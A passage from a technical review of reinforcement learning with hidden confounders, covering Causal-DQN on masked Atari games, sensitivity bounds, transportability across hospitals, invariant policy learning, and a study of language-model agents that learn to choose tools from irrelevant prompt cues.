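Li and colleagues trained Causal-DQN for a million steps on each game and averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with an ordinary DQN trained on the demonstrator's play, and with a DQN that played the masked games itself. All the learners saw greyscale images, while the demonstrator saw colour and had a memory of earlier frames.

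| Game | Hidden from the learner | Random play | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Score, lives | 6 | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | Score, lives | 210 | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | Score, time, right half of the ring | 0.1 | 89 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 1.7 | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
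| ChopperCommand | Score, lives, radar | 811 | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | Score, the gopher's tunnel | 258 | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | Score, lives | 259 | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
| MsPacman | Score, lives | 307 | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | Score, opponent | −20.7 | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | Colour | 164 | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
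| RoadRunner | Score, lives, scenery | 12 | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 68 | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's score across the games. DQN averaged 0.10 times the demonstrator's score when trained on the same confounded data and 0.13 times when trained directly on the masked screens. Adding a memory to the DQN that learned from the demonstrator did not help (0.09).

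Causal-DQN outscored the demonstrator in seven games, sometimes with a different style of play. In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a tunnelling gopher. The demonstrator tracks the gopher while it is underground. Causal-DQN cannot see the tunnel, so it waits near the centre and moves when the gopher breaks through the surface. This strategy works better than the demonstrator's.

### How much of the gain comes from confounding

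The DQN that plays for itself has no action confounding, and its score is low because its training was short. Li and colleagues stopped at one million steps because of limited time and computing power, and they remark that its learning curve usually starts to rise after about three million. The comparison therefore shows that Causal-DQN learns faster with an expert's help, but not which method would be better after long training.

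The DQN trained on the demonstrator's play is the more relevant comparison, but it may not fail mainly because of confounding. In six of the games, Li and colleagues masked only the score and the remaining lives. They note that these can reveal the difficulty level, but it is hard to see how hiding them would make a learner worse than random play at Breakout. A more ordinary explanation is that DQN updates its prediction only for the recorded action. Its predictions for actions the demonstrator rarely took can then stay far too high, and the learner chooses those actions. Causal-DQN lowers its predictions for every action the demonstrator did not take, which would fix this problem even if there were no hidden variable.

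Running both methods on unmasked screens would help to separate the explanations. So would a comparison with plain imitation of the demonstrator, or with an offline method that penalises rare actions, since the bound also favours common actions. The baselines included neither type of method. Favouring common actions could be enough to beat the demonstrator, because a learner that always takes an expert's most frequent action avoids the expert's occasional slips.

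With a second demonstrator, which was stronger in most of the games, Causal-DQN averaged 0.55 of the demonstrator's score. It failed at Boxing, scoring −16.9, because the demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum of 100. In Asterix it scored 586 against the demonstrator's 250,182. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator had several equally good actions in the same state, which a deterministic learner cannot represent. The bound may add to the difficulty. If an expert divides its choices evenly among four good actions, each gets credit for only a quarter of its recorded value above the worst case.

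### Hidden causes that last

The proof of the bound requires a fresh, independent $u_t$ at every step. Pong does not meet this condition because the opponent's paddle moves continuously and its position depends on where the ball went earlier. A learner that plays different shots from the demonstrator will therefore face the opponent in different positions, even when the visible part of the screen looks the same. Recorded outcomes then no longer justify the bound, so the good scores in Pong are an experimental result without a guarantee.

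Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, explains why independence matters. If the hidden variable is drawn independently at each step, the visible states still form an ordinary Markov decision process, and only its transition probabilities are uncertain. Unexpected oil shocks, for example, may be roughly independent from quarter to quarter. If the variable persists, as a patient's undocumented chronic illness does between appointments, the visible history contains clues about it, and the current state no longer summarises everything relevant.

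Bruns-Smith compared the two assumptions on four small simulated tasks in which only the first action was confounded. In a grid world where the new policy was worth −0.36, the lower bound on its value was −0.41 when confounders were assumed independent and −2.39 with an earlier method that allows persistent causes. The methods measure the strength of confounding differently, but when Bruns-Smith gave them the same numerical limit, the earlier method's bounds were still unusable on two of the four tasks.

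The recordings allow a partial test of the independence assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) note in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* that, under independence, earlier states and actions should not improve predictions of the next state once the current state and action are known, so the assumption is wrong if they do.

### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

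The causal bound allows for a demonstrator whose choices depend entirely on the hidden variable. Sensitivity models assume that the variable influences those choices less, and so give smaller uncertainty sets. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, used a sensitivity model to learn treatment policies, with hormone replacement therapy as a case study. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the parallel clinical trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease became more common.

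The model works with odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. It assumes that knowing $u$ changes the odds of the recorded action by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{P(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-P(a \mid s,u)\big)}{P(a \mid s)\,/\,\big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

Kallus and Zhou apply this to single decisions, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou to sequences. Write $p$ for $P(a \mid s)$. The true probability of each next state then lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times its recorded probability, where

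$$\alpha = p + \frac{1-p}{\Lambda}, \qquad \beta = p + \Lambda(1-p).$$

When $\Lambda = 1$, both factors are 1 and the set contains only the recorded model. As $\Lambda$ grows, $\alpha$ falls towards $p$ and $\beta$ grows without limit, so the set approaches the contaminated one. Suppose that the rewards in the two-action example are always 0 or 1. The lower bounds are then:

| $\Lambda$ | Action A (chosen 30% of the time) | Action B (chosen 70% of the time) |
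|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The order reverses at a $\Lambda$ of about 7.5. At that strength, hidden information could move the demonstrator's probability of choosing A from 30% to anywhere between 5% and 76%. A designer who considers such a strong influence implausible can choose A.

The right $\Lambda$ cannot be determined from the recordings. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the common practice of choosing it by comparison with measured variables. If smoking has an effect equivalent to $\Lambda = 1.5$, for example, an expert who doubts that any hidden variable matters twice as much might set $\Lambda = 3$. A finite $\Lambda$ also rules out some realistic behaviour. The demonstrator in the windy corridor never steps forward in a bad wind, so its odds of doing so are zero, which violates every finite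 limit. Like a KL ball, the set then omits the lava, because no step forward in the recordings led there.

An expert who understands the environment can also set a limit on how much the hidden variable affects the next state. In Bruns-Smith's grid world, with the recordings alone, a new policy was guaranteed to beat the recorded one only while the odds factor stayed below 3. When the hidden variable's effect on the odds of each next state was also limited to a factor of 2, the guarantee held for every odds factor tested, up to 10.

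Kallus and Zhou choose the policy that minimises the worst-case shortfall against a baseline, such as current medical practice. The learned policy therefore departs from the baseline only where the evidence supports doing so even under the assumed amount of confounding. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly formulates the same kind of problem as distributionally robust optimisation, with either the worst-case outcome or the worst-case improvement as the objective.

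### Reward shaping and continuous control

Confounded recordings can also speed up an agent that will go on to practise for itself. Reward shaping adds a bonus for moving to a more promising state, so that the agent does not have to wait for a distant reward. If $\phi(s)$ measures how promising a state is, the new reward in a task of fixed length is

$$r' = r + \phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

With $\phi$ set to zero at the end, the bonuses add up to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the best policies stay the same. A misleading $\phi$ can still slow learning considerably. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot whose true value is 5.0 when it is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. The value estimated from recordings of a skilled demonstrator, which senses the right step size, is 10 for both states.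 The estimates from recordings of an incompetent demonstrator are −23 for unstable and −42 for stable, so shaping based on them would penalise the robot for regaining its balance.

The proposed remedy is to set $\phi$ to an upper bound, computed from the highest reward and the best next state instead of the lowest and worst. Optimism suits an agent that can experiment, because the agent can correct an overestimate by trying the state. With recordings from several demonstrators, the method takes the lowest upper bound for each state, since all the bounds are valid.

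Continuous actions, such as the torque in a robot's joint, create a further problem. A demonstrator has zero probability of choosing any exact torque, so $P(a \mid s) = 0$ for every action and the bounds are uninformative. Huang, Bo and Zhang add a smoothness assumption that similar states, actions and demonstrator choices lead to similar outcomes. Recordings of one action then limit the possible outcomes of nearby actions. Their method trains on pessimistic simulated continuations of the recordings. It succeeded substantially more often than the standard method on goal-reaching tasks with confounded demonstrations.

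*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends reward shaping to continuous control tasks. In one task, the learner controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without seeing the angle of its thigh joint. SAC achieved less than half of its usual performance under this restriction. Shaping with an approximate upper bound outperformed both no shaping and shaping that ignores confounding. However, the approximations are substantial, so the theorem about the exact upper bound does not cover this result. The program fits a bell curve to the demonstrator's actions, averages over those actions instead of searching for the best one, and considers only nearby next states.

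Some methods with similar names address a different problem. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Vo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of SAC by adding random disturbances to the agent's own actions during training and evaluation. These disturbances are more like a faulty motor than a demonstrator with better information.

### Randomised simulators and privileged teachers

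Domain randomisation varies the environment, but the bias in the recordings comes from how the demonstrator chose actions. Varying a simulator does not change which shots the Pong demonstrator played, or when. Randomisation can even preserve the error if the simulator is built from the recordings. Centre shots will win 90% of the time in that simulator, and varying the rate between 85% and 95% will not bring it close to the true 50%.

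Randomising the actions does help, and Kallus and Zhou point out that clinical trials assign treatments at random for this reason. If a designer already has an accurate simulator, the learner can practise there with its own actions and does not need the recordings.

Domain randomisation can also lead to confounded data. Robot engineers sometimes train a teacher policy that has access to everything in the simulator, including the randomised parameters, then use its behaviour to train a student that has only the real robot's sensors. Juliani and colleagues warn that such a difference in sensors confounds the teacher's data.

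For example, suppose a puck needs a hard push when friction is high and a gentle one when it is low, and the two levels of friction are equally common. The right push succeeds 95% of the time and the wrong one 15%. A teacher that sees the friction always chooses the right push, so both hard and gentle pushes succeed 95% of the time in its data. A student that cannot see the friction will succeed only 55% of the time with either push. The teacher's choices linked the friction to the actions in the data, even though the designer drew the friction at random.

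The designer can read the friction from the simulator, store it with the data and correct for it, using the same weighting as in the formula for the doctor's patients. But this requires a teacher that sometimes makes the wrong push, because otherwise the data contain no gentle pushes at high friction. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the randomised parameters only to the critic, not to the policy that chose the actions.

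The causal bound does not fit privileged teachers well. Friction usually stays fixed for an episode, which violates the bound's assumption of independent draws. The bound also treats each step separately, so it does not account for what a student with memory could infer.

### When the game itself changes

The causal bound protects against what the recordings leave out about one environment, but not against changes to that environment after training. Suppose the wind in the corridor is safe 80% of the time and the demonstrator steps forward exactly when it is safe. If a safe crossing earns 1 and falling into the lava earns 0, the lower bound for stepping forward is 0.8, which is also its true value for a learner that cannot feel the wind. If the wind's distribution $P(u)$ later changes so that the wind is safe only 40% of the time, the true value falls to 0.4, below the bound, even though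 the wind still affects each step in the same way.

Covering both problems requires a second layer of robustness. If the distribution of the wind may shift by up to $\sigma$ in total variation, the guarantee for this single step becomes $0.8-\sigma$, or 0.4 for the shift in the example. The losses accumulate over many steps, and the bound is already loose without them.

Li and colleagues evaluated every learner on the same masked game its training data came from, with the same opponents and rules, so the Atari experiments do not test this second kind of robustness.

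## Data from several places with different hidden causes

Confounded data is harder to use when the policy has to work somewhere other than where the data was recorded. A hospital may want to learn from the records of other hospitals, where doctors relied on information they never wrote down and treated a different mix of patients. Those records give biased estimates of what the treatments did there, and even unbiased estimates might not hold at the new hospital.

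### Recordings that fit two opposite policies

In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) start with an agent that imitates an expert and receives no rewards. Each episode has a context, such as a patient's disabilities and preferences, which can affect both the rewards and the dynamics. The expert saw the context and acted optimally, but the recordings omit the context. Unlike the Atari learner, the agent will see the context when it acts, so it has to work out what the expert did in each context. The mix of contexts at deployment may also differ from the mix in the recordings, which they call covariate shift.

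Let $d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, averaged over contexts drawn from the distribution $\rho$. The recordings reveal this quantity for the expert but neither the expert's policy nor the distribution of contexts. They therefore cannot separate two policies if some pair of distributions satisfies

$$d^{\pi_1}_{\rho_1}(s,a) = d^{\pi_2}_{\rho_2}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s,a.$$

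For example, suppose a care robot hands patients a cup, and the recordings show the expert offering it to the left hand 70% of the time. At least two explanations fit:

| Expert's rule | Recorded patients with a stronger left hand | Cups offered to the left hand |
|---|---|---|
| Offer it to the stronger hand | 70% | 70% |
| Offer it to the weaker hand | 30% | 70% |

The first rule makes sense if the aim is to help patients drink, the second if the aim is to exercise the weaker hand. The robot can see which hand is stronger in each new patient, but it doesn't know which rule to follow, and the wrong rule fails with every patient. If it knew that 70% of the recorded patients had a stronger left hand, it could reject the second rule, but if the figure were 50%, knowing it would not help.

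Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of policies exists whenever the context does not affect the dynamics and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Each policy is optimal for one possible reward function and the worst possible policy for another. In a simulated recommendation system, they trained an imitator on 100 expert trajectories and gradually changed the mix of users. Once the new mix mirrored the recorded one, the imitator's policy was catastrophic, although it still looked optimal by the imitator's own measure.

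They also state that imitation succeeds if the reward does not depend on the context, because any policy that reproduces the recorded visits is then optimal. This theorem needs a further condition, because such a policy earns only what the expert earned in the recordings, and a higher reward may be possible under the new mix of contexts. Suppose a door was locked in half of the recorded episodes, and the expert waited in those and reached the goal in the others. At deployment the door is always open. A policy that goes to the goal only in rooms with red walls, which make up half of all rooms, reproduces the recorded visits exactly but earns only half the available reward.

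### What rewards add

An agent that receives rewards can find out which rule is right by offering a few cups. Recordings may still help in longer tasks, such as by showing how to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. One way to use them is to penalise the agent for behaving differently from the expert, but the penalty misleads the agent when the contexts have changed. If only 20% of new patients have a stronger left hand, the rule that helps them drink offers the cup to the left hand 20% of the time, and the penalty pushes that share towards the expert's 70%.

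Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore let the program reweight the recordings before comparing them with the agent's behaviour:

$$\max_\pi \Big[ J(\pi) - \lambda \min_{\rho} D\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o},\, d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}\big) \Big].$$

Here $\rho_o$ is the distribution of contexts at deployment, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program tries random weightings of whole trajectories and keeps the one closest to the agent's current behaviour. If every context at deployment also occurs in the recordings, some weighting removes the penalty for the expert's policy, which therefore stays optimal. In the cup example, another weighting removes the penalty for the opposite rule, so only the rewards distinguish that rule from the expert's policy.

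The paper proves that an idealised version converges to the solution of this problem, but does not prove that the recordings speed up learning. In four simulated care tasks (feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking), agents with recordings learned better policies than agents with rewards alone, even without reweighting. Reweighting sometimes improved the results considerably.

### Marking what differs between sites

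*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) covers the case where nobody can practise at the new site. Its method combines recordings from several sites with causal knowledge of how the sites differ. It builds on the theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. The theory concerns when data from some sites determine the effect of an action at another site, called the target.

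The main tool is a selection diagram, a causal graph that all the sites share, with an extra square node pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between a data site and the target. Omitting a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same at both. If the only square points at the action, it does little harm, because the new policy will replace the old way of choosing actions.

Data from different sites can help with different parts of the same problem. Liao and colleagues give the example of controlling a strain of influenza in one region. Records of the same strain in other regions, and of related strains in the same region, may each share some mechanisms with the target, although neither data set matches it fully.

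### Two hospitals that favour the wrong drug

In a constructed example, a target hospital must choose between drugs A and B for an infection. Recovery depends on whether the bacteria are resistant, but the laboratory result arrives too late to guide the choice. At a second hospital, the drugs work as they do at the target, but resistance is rarer. A third hospital has the target's rate of resistance but a weaker batch of drug B.

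| Site | Share resistant | Recovery with A (sensitive / resistant) | Recovery with B (sensitive / resistant) | Overall with A | Overall with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 20% | 90% / 30% | 70% / 60% | 78% | 68% |
| Second hospital | 70% | 90% / 30% | 40% / 35% | 48% | 36.5% |
| Target | 70% | 90% / 30% | 70% / 60% | 48% | 63% |

Drug A is better at both hospitals that supply data, but drug B is better at the target. Pooling the records would not reveal that B is better there, but we can show this as follows. Let $x$ be what the doctor can see (such as the patient's age), $w$ the resistance of the bacteria, $a$ the drug and $Y$ recovery. Stars mark the target, and 1 and 2 mark the hospitals.

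1. Split the target's average recovery by resistance:
$$\mathbb{E}^*[Y \mid x, do(a)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}^*[Y \mid x,w,do(a)]\,P^*(w \mid x,do(a)).$$
2. The drug does not affect which bacteria the patient arrived with, so $P^*(w \mid x,do(a)) = P^*(w \mid x)$. A variable that the action cannot affect is called a negative outcome, a kind of negative control.
3. If no hidden cause affects both resistance and recovery, observing $w$ and setting it give the same average recovery. The first factor becomes $\mathbb{E}^*[Y \mid x,do(w,a)]$.
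4. The first hospital has squares only on the drug and on resistance. Setting both variables removes the influence of those squares, so this factor equals $\mathbb{E}^{(1)}[Y \mid x,do(w,a)]$.
5. The second hospital has no square on resistance, so $P^*(w \mid x) = P^{(2)}(w \mid x)$.

The result uses one factor from each hospital:

$$\mathbb{E}^*[Y \mid x,do(a)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}^{(1)}[Y \mid x,do(w,a)]\,P^{(2)}(w \mid x).$$

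For drug B it gives $0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.63$.

The fourth step fails if the first site also has a square on $x$ and a hidden cause links $x$ to the outcome. Brightness and unrecorded traffic have this structure. Recording the traffic at the data sites solves the problem, because traffic can then serve as $w$. One city's logs show which speed suits which traffic, and counts from the new city show how traffic varies with brightness there. The car can still use brightness, but with the new city's correlation instead of the old one.

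### Instruments and proxies

The table lists the drugs' true effects, which the records may not show. If doctors at the first hospital gave drug A to patients who looked frail but never recorded their frailty, the recovery rates are biased. One remedy is an instrument, a variable that influences the action, is independent of the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the action.

The pharmacy's stock might serve as an instrumental variable. Suppose that having drug B in stock raises its use from 20% to 60% of patients, and recovery from 50% to 56%. If the drug helps everyone equally, its effect on the chance of recovery is $0.06/0.40$, or 15 percentage points.

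Liao and colleagues generalise this calculation with a bridge function $h(w,a,x)$, which must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}^{(1)}\big[h(W,A,X) - Y \mid X,Z\big] = 0,$$

where $Z$ stands for the instruments. Predictions have to be right on average for each value of $X$ and $Z$. They need not be right on average for each drug that patients actually received, which ordinary regression would require and which would bring back the bias. Since hidden causes may also link the drug to $w$, the method uses two instruments, one that shifts the choice of drug and another that shifts $w$.

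With valid instruments, $h$ equals the interventional average $\mathbb{E}^{(1)}[Y \mid x,do(w,a)]$ under two further assumptions. First, the hidden cause may raise or lower the outcome but must not change how much an action helps. This assumption fails for the doctor's patients described earlier, because treatment helped severe cases more than mild ones. Second, the instruments must create enough variation that only one function satisfies the equation, a condition called completeness. Averaging $h$ over the second hospital's distribution of $w$ then gives the effect at the target.

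If the action does affect $w$, for example because $w$ is the level of the drug in the blood, confounding can also bias the second hospital's records of $w$. Liao and colleagues correct for this with proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden cause, such as a nurse's notes that partly reflect frailty. A second bridge function uses the proxies in place of the hidden cause. For other graphs, they suggest first finding which effects can be recovered with instruments and proxies, then running an existing algorithm that either combines those effects into a formula for the target or reports failure.

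### Choosing a policy from a confidence set

With limited data, many bridge functions satisfy the equations about equally well. To measure how badly a function violates them, the program searches for a test function $\theta$ that exposes the violation:

$$L(h) = \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(h(W,A,X)-Y)\,\theta(X,Z) - \tfrac12\,\theta(X,Z)^2\Big].$$

If $\theta$ is flexible enough, this is half the average squared violation. The program adds the losses for all the equations and keeps every set of functions whose total is close to the minimum. These functions imply a confidence set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible action effects $g(a,x)$ at the target. The chosen policy solves

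$$\max_\pi \min_{g \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^*}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,g(a,x)\Big].$$

Suppose the data are consistent with recovery rates of 46–50% for drug A and 40–80% for drug B. The policy prescribes A until more data raise B's lower limit above A's. Distributionally robust training has the same max–min form, but here the set of possible rates represents sampling error and shrinks as records accumulate, unlike the set behind the Atari bound.

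For linear functions with about $d$ parameters, Liao and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best return at the target shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the size of the smallest data set. The guarantee requires a correct diagram, valid instruments and function classes that contain the true functions. The data must also cover the situations that would arise under the best target policy, and poor coverage multiplies the error.

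The version for sequences of decisions repeats the construction at each step and assumes that the next state is normally distributed around its estimated mean, with known variance. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the task's length and is looser when the instruments are weak.

### Simulated sites

Liao and colleagues tested the method in simulations where they could calculate the true answer. The first involved a single decision. The second had four states, four actions and five steps. They compared the full method with versions that each left something out:

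| Method | Error in estimated effects, one decision | Shortfall in return, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 with 16,000 records per site | 0.005 with 32,000 episodes per site |
| First site only, with instruments | Levels off near 0.24 | Levels off near 0.02–0.04 |
| Second site only, with instruments | Levels off near 0.37 | Not included |
| Both sites, without instruments | Levels off near 0.30 | Levels off near 0.055 |
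| Ordinary regression on pooled records | Levels off near 0.31 | Levels off near 0.44 |

Only the full method kept improving as the data grew, but it needs a lot of data. With 250 records per site, its error was about 1.7, far above the levels where the biased methods settled. In longer tasks, the biased methods' errors compounded, while the full method's shortfall stayed roughly constant.

The simulations satisfied the method's assumptions about which mechanisms the sites shared. Their one departure from the diagram was that a single hidden cause affected the action, $w$ and the reward. The formula for the average reward still holds, because the hidden cause enters the reward only as an added term. Weaker instruments and a reward too complicated for the bridge function gradually increased the shortfall. The comparison did not include domain randomisation or training against an uncertainty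 ball.

### Keeping only the stable features

A designer who can't draw a reliable causal diagram can look for relationships that stay the same across sites. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) do this for single decisions in which hidden causes link the observed features to the reward. They assume that the recorded actions depended only on observed features, so the method does not correct for knowledge that a doctor acted on but did not record.

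A simplified version of their example has a hidden trait $U$ and a test result

$$X = \gamma_e U + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma_e$ depends on the site $e$, and $U$ and the noise are independent standard normal variables. One drug earns $U$ on average and the other earns $-U$. At a site with $\gamma_e = 1$, prescribing the first drug after a positive test and the second after a negative one earns 0.56 on average. At a site with $\gamma_e = -1$, the same rule earns $-0.56$. Ignoring the test earns 0 at both.

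The algorithm looks for sets of features that predict the reward in the same way at every site:

1. Choose a subset of the features.
2. Resample the records to imitate a policy that uses only this subset. Otherwise, a feature outside the subset could still influence the rewards through the old policy's actions.
3. Predict the reward from the subset using data from all sites, and test whether the prediction errors have the same distribution at each site.
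4. If the subset passes, find the best policy that uses only these features.
5. Repeat for the other subsets and return the policy with the highest estimated reward.

If the algorithm identifies the stable subsets correctly, its policy does at least as well at every site as always choosing the same action. Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that the policy has the best worst-case return, provided that for every possible site there is another with the same distribution of features, but where the unstable features carry no information about the hidden causes. Without such sites, the method can be too cautious. For example, if $\gamma_e$ varied only between 0.5 and 1, following the test would earn at least 0.36 at every site, but the algorithm would still reject it.

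The training sites must differ in every relationship that could later change, just as the theorem about randomised robot images required an intervention on every variable. No fixed number of sites guarantees this. Two sites can be enough to show that the test result is unstable if $\gamma_e$ differs between them, but if $\gamma_e$ is the same at every site, even a hundred sites cannot show it, however much they differ in other ways. The formal assumption is that any relationship that is stable across the training sites is also stable everywhere else.

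In simulations, Saengkyongam and colleagues found that six training sites made unstable features easier to detect than two, even with the same total number of records. A policy that used only the stable feature had bounded regret at unseen sites, unlike one that used both features. They also applied the method to records of about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The records came from several research groups, which they clustered into four sites that roughly matched continents. On the original data, the method did about as well as methods that ignored invariance, possibly because the sites did not differ enough. Pooling all the data is optimal if the observed features explain every change in reward between sites.

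### Averaging, guarding and inferring

Methods can learn different policies from the same two sites, depending on how they use the data. Suppose there is equal data from sites with $\gamma_e = 1$ and $\gamma_e = 0.5$, where following the test earns 0.56 and 0.36 respectively. Domain randomisation over these sites and worst-case training both keep the test, the first because following it raises the average to 0.46 and the second because following it raises the minimum to 0.36.

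Invariant policy learning instead compares how the test relates to the hidden trait at each site. The best prediction of $U$ is $0.5X$ at the first site and $0.4X$ at the second. With enough data, the algorithm detects this difference, drops the test and earns 0. At a new site with $\gamma_e = -1$, this policy still earns 0, while the other two earn $-0.56$. If the new site resembles the first one, dropping the test lowers the reward by 0.56.

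Transportability can do better than either choice with information about the new site. Suppose the data sites record $U$, and a small survey at the new site measures both $U$ and the test result. The survey shows that a positive test indicates a negative $U$ there. The policy can then reverse its rule and earn 0.56, even though nobody has tried the drugs at the new site.

### Wrong diagrams and shared correlations

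An incorrect diagram can produce a precise but wrong answer. In the hospital example, suppose drug B cures only 35% of resistant infections at the target, instead of 60%, but the diagram has no square on recovery. The formula predicts 63% recovery with drug B, while the true rate is 45.5%, below drug A's 48%. More records from the two hospitals would narrow the confidence set around the wrong value. The pessimistic step does not help, because the confidence set does not account for errors in the diagram.

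Invalid instruments cause a similar problem. If the pharmacy tends to have drug B in stock on quiet days, when better nursing alone raises recovery by 4 points, then only 2 of the 6 points in the earlier calculation come from the drug, and its true effect is 5 points instead of 15. If stock changed the drug's use by only 10 points, the same 4-point bias would add 40 points to the estimate.

Adding squares wherever there is doubt makes the diagram safer but less useful, and with enough squares the algorithm finds no formula. The designer then knows that the data are insufficient, and can look for a site that shares the missing mechanism or run a small randomised trial at the target.

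Invariance tests cannot detect a spurious correlation that every site shares. For example, if traffic follows the same daily rhythm in every recorded city, brightness passes the test. A designer who suspects that the pattern will change can mark it in a selection diagram, but the recordings do not show what will replace it. Someone has to measure traffic in the new city or create crowded nights in a simulator.

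## Language-model agents that pick a tool from an irrelevant cue

A large language model can act as an agent if a program lets it call tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. Engineers often train such agents by rewarding correct answers and letting them learn when a tool helps. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent trained this way can learn to choose a tool because of text unrelated to the question.

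### A cue on half the questions

Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, where a web search usually helps, and half were mathematical problems from DeepMath, which call for Python. In each training run, Yang and colleagues attached one fixed piece of text, the cue, to every question of one kind and to none of the other. Three cues suggested searching: a line of metadata naming a web index, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested programming: a notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and a "code" tag.

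The kind of question determines both whether the cue appears and which tool helps, so it is their common cause. The agent can read the question, so it doesn't need the cue, just as the mouse in the mazes could see the cheese.

Each agent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained on each question about twice. For every question, the training algorithm (GRPO) sampled eight attempts, gave each a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

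Yang and colleagues then gave the agents each test question with and without the cue. Since the question stays the same, any systematic difference in tool use is an effect of the cue. They also used two datasets that were not in the training set, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 2Wiki (factual questions that combine several facts).

### Many needless searches, few extra errors

Agents that had seen a search cue on factual questions often searched the web when the same cue appeared on a mathematical one:

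| Cue | Test set | Searches, with cue | Searches, without | Accuracy, with cue | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
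| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

The web-index cue raised needless searches by 19.9 percentage points on DeepMath and 39.2 on GSM8K. In agents trained without a cue, the same texts raised searches by less than 2 points, so the association came from training.

On GSM8K, the web-index cue lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a developer who checked only final answers could easily miss the problem. The answer-format cue lowered it by 11.8 points, more than the 9.5-point rise in searches, so the extra searches cannot explain the whole drop. The formatting instruction itself probably caused some of it.

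Code cues attached to mathematical questions had little effect. On Natural Questions, the notebook header lowered needless Python use by 0.3 points and the code tag raised it by 0.7. The script line raised it by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in an agent trained without any cue.

### Competence, or a tool that pays

Yang and colleagues explain this asymmetry by arguing that the agent links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

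The code cues might also simply have been weaker. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, attaching code cues to factual questions and search cues to mathematical ones. The table shows how much each kind of cue raised needless use of the tool that suited its training questions, in percentage points across both test sets:

| Cue attached to | Search cues | Code cues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (needless searches) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
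| Mathematical questions (needless Python) | −1.2 to +2.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible and that a match between the cue's meaning and the tool strengthens it. The evidence for the effect of the match is fairly direct, because the two cells in the top row have the same questions and tool and differ only in the cue. The evidence for the role of competence is weaker, because it comes from comparing search on factual questions with Python on mathematical ones, and these differ in much more than how well the agent learned them. The experiment has no case in which the agent learned to use Python well.

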